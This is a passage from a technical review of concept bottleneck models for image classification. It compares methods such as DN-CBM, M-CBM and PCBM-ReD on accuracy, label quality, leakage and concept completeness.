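where s₁ and s₂ are the latent's similarities to the two known concepts. For example, the two distances might have a similarity of −0.7, and a latent for depth might have similarities of −0.6 and −0.5 to them. The product is 0.30, which is positive, so the three are frustrated. The strength of the frustration is 0.30, and the score for a pair of concepts uses the latent with the highest strength.

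Ordinary cosine similarity treats all directions in activation space equally. Parisini and colleagues instead train a separate classifier for the task and give more weight to directions that affect its uncertain predictions. In simulations based on the flat-Earth example, the weighted similarity gave higher frustration scores for a round world than for a flat one (p = 0.005), while ordinary cosine similarity didn't distinguish them (p = 0.118).

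They also derive how accurate a classifier can be when it knows only some of the relevant concepts, assuming normally distributed concepts with linear effects:

accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) arctan √(signal / noise)

The signal is the variance in the outcome that the known concepts can predict, including the part they predict through their statistical relationship with the missing concepts. The noise is the remaining variance.

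A simplified example has one known concept k and one missing concept u = r·k + e, where k and e are independent with variance 1. The correct answer is "yes" when k + u is above zero. Since k + u = (1 + r)k + e, the signal from k has variance (1 + r)² and the noise from e has variance 1. The best accuracy from k alone is 75% if the concepts are unrelated (r = 0), 81% if they reinforce each other (r = 0.5), and 65% if they oppose each other (r = −0.5). A classifier given both concepts would always be right, so the errors come from the missing concept rather than from the task itself.

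Parisini and colleagues found the same pattern in 600 synthetic datasets with several known and missing concepts. When the missing concepts conflicted with the relationships among the known ones, CBMs were less accurate and also predicted the known concepts less accurately. Ordinary networks did about equally well whether the missing concepts conflicted with those relationships or reinforced them.

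The evidence from real data is weaker. One test used 28,000 news headlines labelled as sarcastic or not. Positive and negative sentiment tend to exclude each other, but both tend to increase with intensity. The researchers trained one CBM without intensity as a concept and another with it, and the frustration score for positive and negative sentiment was lower in the second. A test on telling gulls from terns gave a similar result when the researchers added "solid wing pattern" to the concepts "white upperparts" and "gull-like shape".

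Both differences were barely significant (p = 0.0488), with ten cross-validation runs in each test. The researchers also knew in advance which concept they had left out, so the tests don't show that someone could use the score to decide which concept to add to an incomplete list. A high score does identify a particular latent, which a person could try to name.

### Using discovered concepts directly

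A designer can build a classifier from concepts that an SAE has already found, instead of filling gaps in a prepared list. DN-CBM, the method of Rao and colleagues, trains a sparse linear classifier on the SAE's latents. The SAE learned from a general collection of captioned web images, so DN-CBM uses the same latents for every classification task.

The table compares DN-CBM with two CBMs that start from concepts written by a language model, and with a linear probe that uses CLIP's vectors without concepts. All four use CLIP's ResNet-50 image encoder. Places365 is a dataset of scenes.

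| Classifier | ImageNet | Places365 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 73.3% | 53.4% | 88.7% | 70.3% |
| Label-free CBM | 67.5% | 49.0% | 86.4% | 65.1% |
| LaBo | 68.9% | – | 87.9% | 69.1% |
| DN-CBM | 72.9% | 53.5% | 87.6% | 67.5% |

DN-CBM came close to the linear probe's accuracy on ImageNet and matched it on Places365. Rao and colleagues suggest that DN-CBM does well on scenes because they contain many ordinary objects that also appear in the web images.

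These results come from DN-CBM without a limit on the number of concepts per decision. When De Santis and colleagues limited it so that an average of five concepts accounted for 95% of each category's score, its accuracy on ImageNet was only 46.7%. With CLIP's larger ViT-B/16 encoder, the limit lowered accuracy from 79.5% to 60.2%. General-purpose latents can therefore support accurate classification, but usually not with explanations short enough for a person to read.

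### Labelling discovered concepts and learning them again

DN-CBM's explanations are correct only if its latents are named correctly. M-CBM, the method of De Santis and colleagues, treats the names as hypotheses. It uses the latents to help choose which images to label, then trains new units on the labelled images.

For each concept, the researchers select up to 500 images that activate the latent strongly and an equal number that don't, with the same mix of random and similar-looking images as in the naming step. GPT-4.1 receives 25 of these images at a time in a grid, along with the concept's name and 25 reference images that activate the latent most. It then marks the concept as present or absent in each image in the grid.

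This gives about 1,000 labelled images per concept. Most combinations of image and concept remain unlabelled, and training ignores them. If GPT-4.1 has checked a photograph for "black mask across eyes" but not for "red breast", the photograph helps train only the unit for the first concept. The new concept layer is a linear layer on top of the original network, which stays fixed. A sparse linear classifier then predicts the category from the concept scores.

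The table shows accuracy under the five-concept limit. VLG-CBM appears in the modified version, whose detector searches every image for every concept.

| Model | Birds (CUB) | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.67% | 79.37% | 76.15% |
| M-CBM | 73.70% | 72.75% | 72.18% |
| VLG-CBM, modified | 69.12% | 64.55% | Too costly |
| Label-free CBM | 58.08% | 61.44% | 62.20% |
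| DN-CBM, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 48.12% | 43.92% | 60.23% |
| DN-CBM, CLIP ResNet-50 | 38.21% | 35.38% | 46.71% |

M-CBM was the most accurate CBM on all three datasets, but was still 3 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the original networks. Allowing more concepts narrowed the gap. M-CBM's accuracy averaged 74.18% on birds and 73.64% on ImageNet across six limits from 5 to 30 concepts.

The comparison with DN-CBM doesn't isolate the effect of relabelling, because DN-CBM works only with CLIP, while the other CBMs used the original networks in the table. The bird and skin lesion networks had been trained for those tasks, which gives M-CBM an additional advantage on them.

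The standard VLG-CBM reached 75.8% accuracy on birds in the VLG-CBM paper with an average of five nonzero final-layer weights per species, which is also higher than M-CBM's 72.5% under the same rule. De Santis and colleagues left the standard version out of the main comparison because its labels leak information about the species.

### How good the labels are, and what they cost

On new images, M-CBM's new units predicted GPT-4.1's labels with an average score of 0.90 for birds and 0.89 for ImageNet, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The modified VLG-CBM scored 0.62 for birds. However, each method's score depends on its own labels, so a high score shows that the units learned the labels consistently but doesn't show that the labels are correct.

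Showing GPT-4.1 one image at a time instead of a grid raised its agreement with the human bird annotations from 69.5% to 74.0%. But it required 25 times as many requests, which would raise the cost of labelling ImageNet's 2,648 concepts from about $370 to $9,250. With the grid, labelling cost about $39 for the 278 bird concepts and $10 for the 73 skin lesion concepts. Running the modified VLG-CBM on ImageNet would have taken about 300 days on one GPU.

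A polysemantic latent could supply misleading reference images. To test the effect, De Santis and colleagues replaced 5 of the 25 reference images with images of a different concept. GPT-4.1 then wrongly marked 23.2% of new images containing that concept as positive, compared with 19.8% of ordinary negative images. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so a few bad references seem to do little harm. The error rate was high even for ordinary negative images, though mistakes in the human annotations probably account for some of it.

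The choice of labelling model affects accuracy more. Replacing GPT-4.1 with the open model InternVL3.5 lowered accuracy under the five-concept limit from 72.2% to 56.8% on ImageNet, but only from 73.7% to 71.4% on birds. The names InternVL3.5 produced were more generic, so more of them were merged, leaving 1,768 concepts for ImageNet and 195 for birds.

The small loss on birds is only partly reassuring, because the classifier stayed accurate while detecting its concepts much less reliably. Its score for predicting the concept labels fell from 0.90 to 0.74. De Santis and colleagues suggest that leakage may explain this, since distinguishing 200 species takes less information than distinguishing 1,000 varied categories.

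### Choosing concepts for each image

PCBM-ReD, which *Concepts from Representations* introduces, also discovers concepts with an SAE but doesn't train new units to detect them. It builds a classifier in four steps:

1. For each latent, a multimodal model describes the images that activate it most, and a language model summarizes the descriptions as candidate concepts. The language model also scores the candidates, and the method drops those that aren't visible, don't help distinguish the categories or describe only the background.
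2. A selection algorithm uses CLIP's text vectors for the remaining concepts to reconstruct a sample of image vectors. It adds one concept at a time, always choosing the one that reduces the total error most.
3. For each new image, a sparse coding algorithm reconstructs the image's CLIP vector as a weighted sum of a few concept vectors. The weights are the concept values, and the method discards whatever the sum leaves out.
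4. A linear classifier predicts the category from the reconstructed vector.

The selection in the second step uses no category labels and avoids redundancy. If the list already includes "red breast", adding "reddish chest" barely reduces the error because the two have similar vectors, so the algorithm picks something like "forked tail" instead.

The third step selects concepts separately for each image. In M-CBM, every concept has a value for every image, and the sparse final layer determines which concepts can affect each category. In PCBM-ReD, most concepts have a value of zero for any given image, but the few that remain can affect every category. PCBM-ReD can therefore use different concepts to explain two photographs of the same species, for example if only one shows the tail.

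The final layer still works like that of a CBM. If an image's reconstruction is w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ and v is the classifier's weight vector for "robin", the robin score is

w₁(v·c₁) + w₂(v·c₂) + a constant

so each concept's contribution is its value for the image multiplied by a fixed weight for the category.

Across 11 datasets, PCBM-ReD averaged 86.97% accuracy with CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder, compared with 87.38% for a linear probe and 85.72% for LaBo. With the ResNet-50 encoder, it reached 72.0% on birds, compared with 72.1% for the probe and 68.4% for DN-CBM. Without training on labelled images, it matched CLIP's own average accuracy of 69.7%. Label-free CBMs and M-CBM need labelled categories to train their final classifier, so they can't be used this way.

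In tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and bird images, accuracy nearly stopped improving once the list had about 300 concepts. Selecting concepts by reconstruction worked better than selecting them at random, especially for short lists. Concepts from a different image encoder lowered accuracy, which supports starting from what the encoder itself represents.

However, the classifier uses the reconstructed vector, so it can be accurate when the reconstruction is close, even if the words don't describe the image. For example, the most important concept for a correctly classified Tibetan terrier, a shaggy dog, was "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes". Still, 39 volunteers in a study rated PCBM-ReD's explanations higher overall than those based on concepts that a language model had written without seeing any images.

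### A rough completeness ratio

The accuracy figures allow a rough comparison in the style of Yeh and colleagues. With 200 bird species, chance is 0.5%, so the ratio for M-CBM under the five-concept limit is

(73.70 − 0.5) / (76.67 − 0.5) = 73.20 / 76.17 ≈ 0.96

For ImageNet, where chance accuracy is 0.1%, the completeness score is about 0.95. M-CBM thus keeps about 95% of the original networks' accuracy above chance on both datasets.

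This ratio differs from the completeness score that Yeh and colleagues define. They convert the concept scores back into an activation and use the network's own final layers, while M-CBM trains a new final classifier. They also measure the best accuracy achievable with all the concept scores, while M-CBM's classifier can use only a few for each decision. The ratio could therefore be higher or lower than their completeness score.

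Leakage also affects M-CBM's ratio of 0.96. Srivastava and colleagues tested a random concept layer on birds, also with about five concepts per category, and it was 68.9% accurate. Dividing that by the same original accuracy of 76.67% gives a ratio of about 0.90, even though the layer's units have no meaning. Only the difference between 0.90 and 0.96 could be evidence for M-CBM's concepts, and even that is uncertain because the two studies limit the number of concepts differently.

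The same calculation gives PCBM-ReD a ratio of more than 0.99 on birds, relative to the linear probe. PCBM-ReD wasn't subject to M-CBM's five-concept limit, so this result doesn't show that its concepts are more complete. A fair comparison would give both methods the same original network and the same number of concepts per decision, and include a version of each with meaningless concepts.
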